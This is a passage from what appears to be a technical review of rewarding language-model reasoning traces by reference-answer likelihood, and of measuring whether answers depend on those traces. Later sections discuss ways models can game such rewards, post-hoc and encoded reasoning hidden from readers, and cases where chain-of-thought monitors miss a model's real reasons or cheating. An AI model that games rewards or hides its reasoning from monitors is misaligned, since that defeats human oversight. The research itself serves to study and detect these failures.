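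The baseline does matter if the reward treats scores above and below it differently. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero for any trace that does no better than an empty one. With a no-trace probability of 0.05, the two worst traces in the example would get equal rewards. With a no-trace probability of 0.95, all four rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. RLPR, which uses average token probabilities, similarly cuts off negative results. A baseline also affects training if it varies with the trace, as in the later story-writing reward, which subtracts part of the benefit a plan gives to a chapter from another book.

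### Learning to plan the next chapter

The baseline had a real effect in the first story-writing study. Gurung and Lapata collected 30 books published in 2024 or later, which their models were unlikely to have seen before. They kept 22 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing, so no book supplied both training and test chapters. This gave 1,004 chapters for training and 181 for testing. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the plans, and a frozen copy of it scored them. The reward rose in steps:

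| Fall in the real chapter's perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

The untrained model's average plan, with an improvement of −0.06%, would have received no reward. Gurung and Lapata chose low thresholds because large improvements were rare at that stage, and a model learns nothing from a group of plans that all get the same reward. The steps also mean that a plan gets no extra reward for an improvement above 2%.

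Training raised the average improvement on the test books in all four genres, from 0.68% to 1.68% for science fiction, from 0.50% to 1.11% for fantasy, from 0.27% to 0.91% for romance and from −0.33% to 0.60% for historical fiction. There were only four test books, so the differences between genres may just reflect variation between individual books.

To find out whether the stories improved too, Gurung and Lapata had the frozen copy write chapters from the plans. They recruited people who worked in creative writing, and each judged which of two chapters was better. Every pair of methods had 20 comparisons, five from each test book, with one judgement per comparison. The table gives the estimated probability that a reader would prefer the chapter written from a trained plan:

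| | Over a chapter written without a plan | Over a chapter from an untrained plan | Over a chapter from a model fine-tuned on the novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% | 89.5% |
| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% | 89.5% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% | 84.2% |
| Development | 52.9% | 66.7% | 89.5% |
| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% | 88.9% |
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% | 90.0% |

The middle column is the best test of the reward, because both chapters in each pair came from the same model with a plan and only the training differed. Its overall figure of 64.7% is encouraging but weak evidence, because with 20 judgements the standard error is about 11 percentage points and chance could easily produce such a result. The large margins in the last column are less informative about the reward, because the fine-tuned model had overfitted and often repeated itself.

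Readers also preferred chapters written from untrained plans to chapters written without a plan (66.7%), although the untrained plans had barely changed the perplexity of the real chapters. A plan can apparently improve a story without bringing it closer to the one the novelist wrote. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the novelist's chapter to the models' chapters.

Gurung and Lapata also compared readers' preferences directly with the improvement in perplexity, and found a rank correlation of 0.33 over 60 judgements. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but with so few judgements its true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even at 0.33, the measure accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in rank. That may be enough for a training signal averaged over thousands of plans, but not to judge a single plan.

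The benefit was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model. Readers preferred the untrained model's plans for creativity and language, though the trained model's plans still did better on most other criteria.

### Thinking before the next word of ordinary text

Most training text has no questions or reference answers, but each word can serve as the answer, with the text before it as the question. Hatamizadeh and colleagues built RLP on this idea. They pick one position in a document, have the model write 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, and reward each thought by how much it raises the log-probability of the actual next token.

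The no-trace baseline comes from a moving average of the model's weights, which keeps 99.9% of its old value at every update and takes 0.1% from the current model. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' formulas, the baseline cancels out of every update, because all 16 thoughts at a position share it and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. The formulas therefore do not support their claim that the average's lag makes it harder for the model to earn rewards by degenerate strategies. The baseline is still useful for monitoring whether thinking helps.

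The table shows average accuracy on sets of mathematics and science tests. Post-training here means further training on worked solutions and then on problems with checkable answers, which was the same for both versions of each model:

| Model | Without RLP | With RLP | Without RLP, after post-training | With RLP, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
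| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

For the larger model, RLP's advantage shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so ordinary post-training could supply most of what RLP had added. On the science tests, with scores averaged over four sampled runs, the RLP version ended slightly behind, at 64.8% against 66.9%.

Extra computation does not explain the small model's gain. With equal computation, RLP averaged 43.4% after training on 170 million tokens, while continued training on ordinary next-token prediction averaged 38.0% after 6 billion. (These averages weight the tests differently from the averages in the table.) RLP also beat an earlier method that rewards a model only for guessing the next token correctly, by 43.4% to 41.7% with equal text and by 42.9% to 35.7% with equal computation.

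RLP rewards the prediction of a single token, the shortest possible reference answer. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues raised the limit on thought length from 64 tokens to 2,048, average accuracy rose from 11.5% to 42.2%.

### What the other methods reward

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced VeriFree, which rewards a trace with the probability of the whole reference answer. On average, this equals the reward from sampling an answer and checking it for an exact match. The advantage is that luck in sampling the answer no longer affects the result, so the updates are less noisy. The main alternatives differ as follows:

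| Method | What a trace is rewarded for |
|---|---|
| VeriFree | The probability of the whole reference answer |
| RLPR | The average probability of the answer's tokens, minus the same average without a trace, with negative results set to zero |
| NOVER | Its rank within the group by answer perplexity, adjusted for the length of the trace |
| JEPO | How much it raises the logarithm of the answer's average probability over the group |
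| OPERA | The number of reflection steps that made the reference more probable, combined with the whole response's rank within the group |

JEPO lies between the probability and log-probability rewards. Tang and colleagues calculate the log of the average probability with all the traces, then leave out each trace in turn and calculate it again. For the four traces in the earlier example, the differences are 1.07, 0.00, −0.28 and −0.29 nats. Nearly all the credit goes to the best trace, as with the probability reward, because one good trace can make the group's average high. But the logarithm keeps the reward usable when every probability in the group is tiny.

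Jiang and colleagues count a reflection step in OPERA if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and the reference becomes more probable after it. They ignore the size of the increase so that random fluctuations cannot produce large rewards, and each additional step adds less reward than the one before. But a step that corrects a mistake counts, and OPERA does not penalise the mistake. A model could therefore get more reward by making a mistake and correcting it than by reasoning correctly from the start. The ranking of whole responses limits this problem only if making and correcting the mistake also leaves the reference less probable at the end.

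OPERA raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on five benchmarks from 18.5 to 41.0. The perplexity reward is only one possible cause of the gain, because the model first trained on 20,000 synthetic reasoning traces, and the reinforcement learning also rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Language models again judged the writing.

The methods also differ in whether they train the model to predict the answer. VeriFree and JEPO add a term that directly raises the probability of the reference answer after each trace, much as ordinary fine-tuning does. The answer can then become more probable because the traces improve or because the model learns what reference answers look like. Tang and colleagues give this term a weight of at most 0.01 for short answers but about 1 for long ones. Gurung and Lapata score traces with a frozen model, so only changes in the traces can make the answer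 more probable.

### More correct answers, worse perplexity

Kwiatkowski and colleagues, at Meta, compared these kinds of reward under the same conditions. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. On short answers, they used MATH and the larger problem collection DeepScaleR, and included a model that earned its reward for correct answers. Another version learned to predict the reference answer straight after the question, with no trace. The results for Llama on MATH were:

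| Training | Correct when choosing the most probable tokens | Correct when sampling | Perplexity | Trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 |
| Reward for correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 320 |
| Log probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 |
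| Reference answers without traces | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 5 |

The model trained without traces solved one problem in seven. The model trained on correctness solved three times as many, but its perplexity was five times as high, so anyone choosing between them by perplexity would pick the less accurate model.

The difference comes from how confident the models are when they are wrong. A perplexity of 13.9 is an average loss of 2.63 nats per token. A model would have that average if it gave the reference answer a probability of 1 on 43% of the problems and gave each token of it a probability of only 0.01 on the rest. A reward for correctness doesn't discourage such low probabilities, because a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the reference had a probability of 0.01 or one in a million. The model without traces is rarely right, but it spreads its probability over plausible numbers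 and so avoids the largest losses.

Rewarding Qwen for correct answers on DeepScaleR raised its success rate from 14.0% to 38.3% but worsened its answer perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9. Estimating likelihood from a single trace exaggerates such perplexities but does not fully explain them. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged over 32 traces on the same problems, Llama trained on correctness still had a perplexity of about 7.5, compared with 2.7 for the version without traces.

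These figures compare different models, and the study does not give each model's perplexity without a trace. The model trained on correctness may well have an even higher perplexity when it answers directly, in which case its traces would still produce a large fall in perplexity. The results are stronger evidence against using perplexity to compare models than against comparing one model's perplexity with and without a trace.

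The log-probability reward gave the lowest perplexity. When the model chose the most probable token each time, its success rate was about the same as with the other rewards. When it sampled its answers, its success rate fell by almost 9 points, because it had learned to leave some probability on answers that might be right. JEPO, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran with groups of four traces, came between the log-probability and probability rewards on both sampled success and perplexity, as its formula would suggest.

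Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the likelihood rewards slightly outperform the reward for correctness when the model always chooses the most probable token. The evidence for this is weak. On MATH the differences were mostly one or two points, with two training runs per method. On DeepScaleR, Llama scored 2 to 4 points higher with the likelihood rewards, but Qwen did no better with log probability than with the reward for correctness. With groups of four traces instead of 32, both models did better on MATH with the reward for correctness than with log probability.

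A later study, *GeneralThinker* (May 2026), also found the two kinds of reward about equal on mathematics and science. It trained Qwen2.5 models on the same data with each reward. Average accuracy was 31.48% with a reward for correct answers and 31.49% with the log-likelihood of the reference answer. On four broader knowledge tests, the likelihood reward did better, at 36.37% against 34.56%. Those tests are multiple-choice, so the reference answers are still short.

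### Long answers and vanishing traces

Kwiatkowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on two datasets with long reference answers. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs and Alpaca contains responses to general instructions. A program cannot easily check either kind of answer, so they dropped the reward for correctness and measured only how predictable the references became. The results on proofs were:

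| Training | Llama: perplexity | Llama: trace length | Qwen: perplexity | Qwen: trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 3.05 | 9 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.77 | 5 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.78 | 14 |
| Reference answers without traces | 3.04 | 5 | 2.77 | 5 |

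The lengths include formatting tokens, which account for all five tokens in the last row. So with the log-probability reward, Llama's traces shrank from hundreds of tokens to about four tokens of text, and Qwen's disappeared. The probability reward preserved the traces only because the models learned nothing from it, since a whole proof has a probability of practically zero after any trace.

Once the traces had disappeared, training with the log-probability reward amounted to ordinary fine-tuning and gave matching perplexity. For Llama, the two differed by 0.0003 nats per token. On the short answers of MATH, the same reward beat training without traces by 0.29 nats per token, lowering perplexity by about 25%. On Alpaca, traces shrank to 14–17 tokens and perplexity again only matched that of ordinary fine-tuning.

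### Why the traces shrink

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, the model predicted the reference proofs better straight after the question than after a trace of its own. The log-probability gain from a trace was therefore negative, and the traces shrank because writing less was the easiest way to raise the reward.

They checked this by sampling 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions. Across all the proof questions, trace length had a slightly positive correlation with log probability, but among traces for the same question the correlation was clearly negative. Only the correlation within a question affects training, because each trace is compared with others for the same question. On MATH, the correlation within questions was negative for log probability and slightly positive for probability. This fits the training runs, in which traces became shorter at first under the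 log-probability reward but not under the probability reward.

The traces grew back on MATH but stayed short on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two possible reasons and consider neither established. One is that long traces take longer to improve, because a single reward for hundreds of tokens makes it hard to tell which tokens helped. They point out that this would not explain why the initial dip depends on the reward, and that if it were the reason, rewarding longer traces should have solved the problem.

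Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest that a model can reason internally while it processes a long answer, so it needs a written trace less. The experiments in which models benefited from filler tokens make this plausible. They propose testing it with answers of intermediate lengths, to see whether the traces disappear at some point.

A simpler explanation is that a proof already contains most of the reasoning a good trace would add. If so, the likelihood of a proof is a poor test of whether reasoning helps a model to write one. The comparison did not measure whether the models' own proofs were correct, so it does not show whether losing the traces made them worse at writing proofs.

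The story-writing plans did not disappear in this way, even though a chapter is also a long reference. This may be because the scoring model was frozen, so it could not learn to predict the chapters, and because an empty plan that left perplexity unchanged would have earned no reward.

### Attempts to keep the reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A penalty for moving away from the original model kept the traces longer, but the reference answers became less probable as the penalty grew.
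- A penalty for every token by which a trace fell short of a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens, had the same drawback.
- A warm start first trained the model to predict the answers after its own traces, without training the traces themselves. In later reinforcement learning, the traces settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched ordinary fine-tuning.

The warm start is the most informative of these remedies. It removed much of the initial disadvantage of having a trace in the prompt, and the model kept producing traces, but they did not make the proofs more predictable. The first two remedies preserved the length of the traces but reduced the quantity the reward was supposed to raise.

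Length rewards caused similar trouble in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), where traces collapsed after about 70 training steps as the model began to guess. A reward that rose with length produced repetitive nonsense up to the token limit, and a reward for reaching a target length produced coherent filler. The paper's solution is to reward length only if the final answer is correct, which does not work for proofs or stories because they have no automatic check.

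Tang and colleagues had a better result with JEPO, which eventually gave reference proofs a higher likelihood than ordinary fine-tuning did. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, that run was about ten times as long as theirs, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues' main experiments also used larger models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Traces may therefore become useful for long answers after enough training, which a short comparison would not show.

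But the likelihood can rise without better reasoning. Tang and colleagues mention that the traces keep changing during training, which makes the supervised part more varied. Training on the same proof after many different traces could reduce overfitting even if the traces contained nothing helpful. Replacing the final model's traces with unrelated ones would show how much their content matters.

*Native Reasoning Models* gives stronger evidence that the choice of reward can prevent the collapse. Wang and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models on 200,000 general questions and answers. With the average token probability as the reward, traces quickly became short and repetitive, much as in the Meta comparison. They blame the many easy tokens in an answer, which can keep the average high even after a trivial trace. They therefore weight each token by its negative log probability without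 a trace, so that tokens the model could already predict hardly count.

With these weights, the traces stayed long, and a language model that judged their quality did not find the decline it found with the plain average. The reported averages over nine benchmarks were:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.4 | 46.0 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 35.7 | 50.8 |
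| Tokens weighted by difficulty | 39.9 | 56.2 |

These results do not contradict the Meta comparison, because they measure benchmark performance rather than the likelihood of long references. The 8-billion-parameter model improved most on GSM8K, from 29.0% to 76.0%, and grade-school arithmetic is the kind of task where a written trace helps most. The training data contained no separate reasoning traces, so the fine-tuned model had not been trained to reason before it answered. This may explain part of its deficit. Rewarding correct answers could also have taught it to reason first, on questions where a program can check the answer.

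## Whether the model's answer depends on the trace

Dependence is the degree to which the model's own answer would change if someone removed or altered the trace. The log-probability gain does not measure this, and the difference matters most when the model is wrong.

### A misleading trace

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours and 35 minutes, so it arrives at 12:15. The model writes that two hours after 9:40 is 11:40, and that another 35 minutes makes 12:05. The probabilities below are made up:

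| Answer | Without the trace | With the trace | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 (reference) | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 |
| 12:05 (the model's own) | 0.10 | 0.95 | +2.25 |

Without the trace, the model's most probable answer would have been correct if no other time had a probability above 0.30. The trace almost completely determines the model's answer even though its gain is negative, so a negative gain does not show that the model ignored its trace.

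The gain can also be large when the model's answer doesn't depend on the trace. Suppose a strong model gives the answer 12:15 a probability of 0.99 with or without its trace, while a weaker model used to score the same trace gives that answer a probability of 0.30 without the trace and 0.98 with it. The gain measured with the weaker model is 1.18 nats, even though the strong model did not need the trace.

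The two quantities are the same when a model scores its own trace and its answer matches the reference, so the log-probability gain then tests whether the answer depends on the trace. For wrong answers, the researcher has to replace the reference with the model's own answer.

Removing the trace only tests whether the model needs it, and a model can follow a trace it doesn't need. Suppose a model finds the right arrival time 95% of the time without a trace, but gives the wrong time, 12:05, whenever its trace contains it. Removing a correct trace would rarely change its answer, but inserting the mistake would.

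### Cutting, altering and rewording the trace

Most tests of dependence descend from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. Its traces were short by current standards, with an average of four sentences. They made four kinds of change:

1. Cut the trace off after each sentence and make the model answer.
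2. Replace one sentence with a mistaken version, and let the model continue from there.
3. Have a language model reword the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, and let the original model continue.
4. Replace the whole trace with dots.

For the first two tests, they calculated how often the answer differed from the original one, averaged over the length of the trace:

| Task | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy gain from the trace, in points |
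|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | +1.0 |
| MMLU (mixed exams) | 12% | 21% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 11% | 20% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7% | 15% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 5% | 11% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 2% | 7% | +0.8 |

On LogiQA, the traces changed many answers but hardly affected accuracy, presumably because they spoiled about as many answers as they corrected. On HellaSwag, they lowered accuracy, yet the model's answers depended on them more than in several tasks where reasoning helped. Lanham and colleagues conclude that dependence has little correlation with accuracy gain. When dependence is measured by cutting the trace, the correlation is about 0.7 across all eight tasks, but about −0.1 without AQuA.

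On every task, adding mistakes to the trace changed more answers than cutting the trace did. One reason may be that a model can follow a trace it doesn't need. Another may be that the model rewrites the rest of the trace after a mistake, which would change some answers by chance.

In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of the population that has at least four. The original trace reached the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%. The altered trace made the correct answer less likely because the model depended on the trace.

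Rewording these traces hardly changed accuracy, so their benefit did not come from their exact phrasing. Dots gave no benefit, although some later models can use filler.

Dependence on the trace also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. The larger model could more often answer directly, which suggests that traces for easy questions will matter less as models improve.

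Newer models make the mistake test harder to interpret. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine reasoning models at five points and let each model continue. They used only problems that all nine could solve, including 600 in mathematics. After most changes, including false facts and wrong steps, the models nearly always recovered, giving the correct answer in a majority of eight attempts.

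If a model's answer stays the same after a disruption to its trace, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have read it closely enough to find the mistake. The second explanation fits these results better, since models often responded to disruptions with phrases of doubt such as "wait", and irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of the trace.

Rewording, which removed phrases of doubt, reduced accuracy more in this study than in the 2023 one. Ordinary phrases can affect how carefully a model continues, so sensitivity to wording is not enough to show that a trace carries a hidden message.

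Cutting a trace short can exaggerate how much the model's answer depends on the trace's content, and control traces can expose this. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. After allowing for this, the study still found that the content of the reasoning had a modest effect, though a smaller one than cutting alone would have suggested.

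Researchers still use the original tests. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, replaces traces with an ellipsis or edits them to imply the opposite answer. Lanham and colleagues could not check their results against an independent view of the model's internal reasoning, and that problem remains. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes all current measures as proxies and recommends using several together.

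### Necessity, paraphrasability and substantivity

Counting changed answers misses any effect too small to change the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore turn three of the tests into scores based on probabilities. The model first writes a trace and an answer. Let p be the probability of that answer after the original trace. The researchers then calculate the probability of the same answer in three other conditions:

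- p_N, with no trace and an instruction not to reason;
- p_P, after a paraphrase of the trace by another model;
- p_S, after an equally long trace for an unrelated task.

The scores are:

necessity = (log p − log p_N) / −(log p + log p_N)

paraphrasability = (log p_P − log p) / −(log p_P + log p)

substantivity = (log p − log p_S) / −(log p + log p_S)

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the minus signs make the denominators positive and the scores lie between −1 and 1. All three scores use the model's own answer, so they work without a reference answer and can detect when the model depends on a misleading trace.

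The combination of scores should distinguish healthy reasoning from three faults. In post-hoc reasoning, the model has settled on its answer before it writes the trace. In encoded reasoning, the wording carries information beyond its ordinary meaning. In internalised reasoning, the model computes the answer while it processes the trace, but the text does not express that computation. The expected scores are:

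| Type of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

To test these predictions, Liu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to show each fault, plus a healthy version for comparison. They chose three tasks that are hard to do without a trace: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate, calculating with dates, and finding the largest connected area of ones in a grid. A different model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% of such problems without a trace and 92.5% to 100% with one.

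They calculated the scores before training and at four points during it, and expressed each change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On all three tasks, necessity fell as expected in the post-hoc model, paraphrasability in the encoded one and substantivity in the internalised one, each relative to the healthy version.

The post-hoc result is the least surprising. The researchers created that fault by putting the correct answer in the question, where it remained when they removed the trace. The model could copy the answer with or without the trace, so necessity had to be low. Detecting when a model has reached an answer internally, without being given it, is a harder test.

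The signal for encoded reasoning was small. Average paraphrasability was between −0.020 and −0.048, depending on the paraphrasing method, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. A score with this much spread may show a shift across hundreds of traces, but it cannot classify a single trace. The signal also faded later in training on the grid task. Substantivity should have stayed the same in the encoded model, but on the calendar task it was still lower at the last measurement than before training.

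Liu and colleagues add that the encoded and internalised models were hard to train without losing accuracy, which may explain some of the unexpected values. They assume the original model is healthy but cannot verify this. Unfamiliar prompts can also inflate the scores, particularly in models trained intensively on one trace format. A trace without these three faults may still not be a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

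The content of a trace can matter very little. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on grade-school problems with the traces swapped between unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid trace, but they still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training.

### High necessity from a tiny change

In the train example, the model gives its own answer, 12:05, a probability of 0.95 with the trace and 0.10 without it. The logarithms are −0.051 and −2.303, so:

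necessity = (−0.051 + 2.303) / (0.051 + 2.303) = 2.251 / 2.354 = 0.96

This is a sensible result, because the model would rarely give that answer without its trace. But compare it with two other cases:

| Probability without the trace | Probability with the trace | Gain for the model's own answer, in nats | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.54 |
| 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

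In the last row, the model would give the same answer 98% of the time without the trace, yet necessity is almost as high as in the first row and far higher than in the second, where the trace makes the answer five times as probable.

This happens because the denominator makes necessity depend only on the ratio of the two logarithms. If r is log p_N divided by log p, necessity equals (r − 1)/(r + 1). When both probabilities are close to 1, both logarithms are close to zero and their ratio can be large (about 20 in the last row). The paper's interpretation, that comparable probabilities give a score near zero, therefore fails for answers the model is almost sure of.

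The normalisation does help with long answers, because necessity stays the same if an answer is twice as long and both logarithms double. But the two probabilities are often both near 1 on easy questions, where one would expect post-hoc reasoning. Reporting both probabilities next to the score would prevent most misreadings.

### Dependence after training for correct answers

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* uses a measure without this fault, alongside its Sufficiency of Reasoning test. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) cuts a trace of T tokens after every token and compares the probability of the model's own answer with its probability after the whole trace:

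CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

Here p_k is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Each distribution has two outcomes, the model's answer and anything else. With natural logarithms, JS ranges from 0 to 0.69. It is 0.43 for probabilities of 0.10 and 0.95, but only 0.005 for 0.98 and 0.999.

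CIR also depends on when the answer becomes probable. If the probability stays at 0.10 for 90% of the trace and then jumps to 0.95, CIR is about 0.39. If the jump comes 5% of the way through, CIR is about 0.02, even if the model needed that opening to answer. A low CIR can therefore mean either that the model never needed the trace or that an early step made the answer probable.

The study trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It usually stayed low on tasks where it started low. Improvements in accuracy correlated significantly with changes in sufficiency (0.57) but not with changes in CIR (0.17). Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

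On matrix puzzles, for example, the model became more accurate while its traces turned into general plans without the intermediate matrices. The researchers infer that the model had effectively chosen its answers before it wrote these traces. CIR alone cannot establish this, because of the early-step problem, but it is supported by a second experiment in which they trained the same model to answer directly. The version with traces was about 5 points less accurate than the direct version on tasks where CIR and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, and about 18 points more accurate on the remaining tasks.

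Training first on a few good traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, raised both measures on eight tasks where they had been close to zero. Without these examples, CIR ended at about 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. Accuracy, which had levelled off at around 30%, rose to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

Adding either measure to the reward also raised both measures without lowering accuracy, and needed no examples. However, a model could in principle earn the CIR reward by postponing the decisive step, since CIR is higher when the answer becomes probable late. A model could also earn the sufficiency reward by restating the question in its trace. The researchers checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question, and sufficiency still improved.

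### Comparing internal signals with the text

Tests that alter the trace change the model's input. Another approach is to leave the trace alone and read the model's internal state as it writes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from a partial trace:

- a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations;
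- a forced answer from the model itself;
- a monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the partial trace and reports whether it indicates a final answer.

They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and on the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together.

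Boppana and colleagues summarise the gap as the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improve. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. They call reasoning "performative" when a model continues to write as if undecided although its answer is already predictable from its internal state. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through the four options three times, while the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to the same answer throughout.

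Some of this gap is built into the method. The monitor is instructed not to work out the answer itself, so it cannot succeed until the trace indicates one, however easy the question is. The rest of the trace can also still matter after the probe becomes confident early on. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in one option, then switched when the trace turned to a difference between two versions of Python.

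On average, though, the later text contributed little on MMLU-Redux, the easier test. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and preserved 97% of the original accuracy. Expressions of reconsideration or sudden insight were also less than half as frequent, per step, in traces where the probe was confident from start to finish, which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty.

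Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made a similar comparison at each step of the trace, using nine models and seven tests. They read the probability of the correct answer from the models' intermediate layers and counted a model as committed once that probability passed 0.3. Whether the model was committed matched whether the trace had stated the answer on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal hardly changed while the trace continued.

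This measure again confuses the dataset's answer with the model's, because it tracks only the dataset's. In the train example, it would not detect the model's firm commitment to 12:05. It can also count normal reasoning as a mismatch, because the earlier steps of a trace can make the result easy to predict just before the trace states it.

The study's experiments on the text test more directly whether the answer depends on it. Replacing the steps where the internal signal had stopped changing shifted accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. Li and colleagues also found that traces raised accuracy most where the internal signal and the text agreed least, with a correlation of −0.42 over 35 combinations of model and test. However, one planning test, ProsQA, accounts for much of that correlation, and the rank correlation was not significant.

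### When a trace is useful to an overseer

A model can depend heavily on a trace that leaves out something important. Suppose a model needs a trace to add up the debts of three loan applicants, then rejects one of them partly because of the applicant's address, which the trace never mentions. Removing the trace would change the decision, but reading it would not reveal the whole reason. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that monitoring can fail in practice even when the model needs its trace to reach the answer.

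*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes three requirements. A trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the model's answer, complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer once the trace is known, and necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. None of these guarantees the others; the loan trace, for example, is necessary but incomplete.

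Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. A score based on blocking access to the trace ranked the models in the opposite order, with Qwen3-8B appearing to depend less on its reasoning. They interpret this as a bias in the score. But acknowledging a hint and needing a trace are different properties, so the rankings need not agree, and with only two models even a random score would match half the time.

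Anwar and colleagues state the condition for monitoring in terms of mutual information. Let X be the prompt, T the trace, O the model's output and M the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If M depends only on the prompt and the output, then:

I(O; T | X) = I(M; T | X) + I(O; T | M, X)

The first term on the right is the part of the trace's information about the output that concerns the property of interest, and the second is everything else. The trace can help even an ideal monitor only if the first term is above zero:

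0 ≤ improvement in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I(M; T | X))

For example, if the trace contains 0.02 nats of information about cheating, reading it can raise the monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The left side of the first equation must also be positive for the trace to help the monitor, but that is not enough. Suppose a model uses its trace to choose between two equally likely sorting methods, and the program follows that choice. The trace then contains 0.69 nats of information about the output. If cheating is equally likely with either method, the trace contains no information about M and doesn't help the monitor.

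A real monitor can fail even when the information is in the trace. It may wrongly predict what the model will do after a given trace, or predict the output correctly but not recognise it as cheating. Anwar and colleagues expect the second error to be more common with current models.

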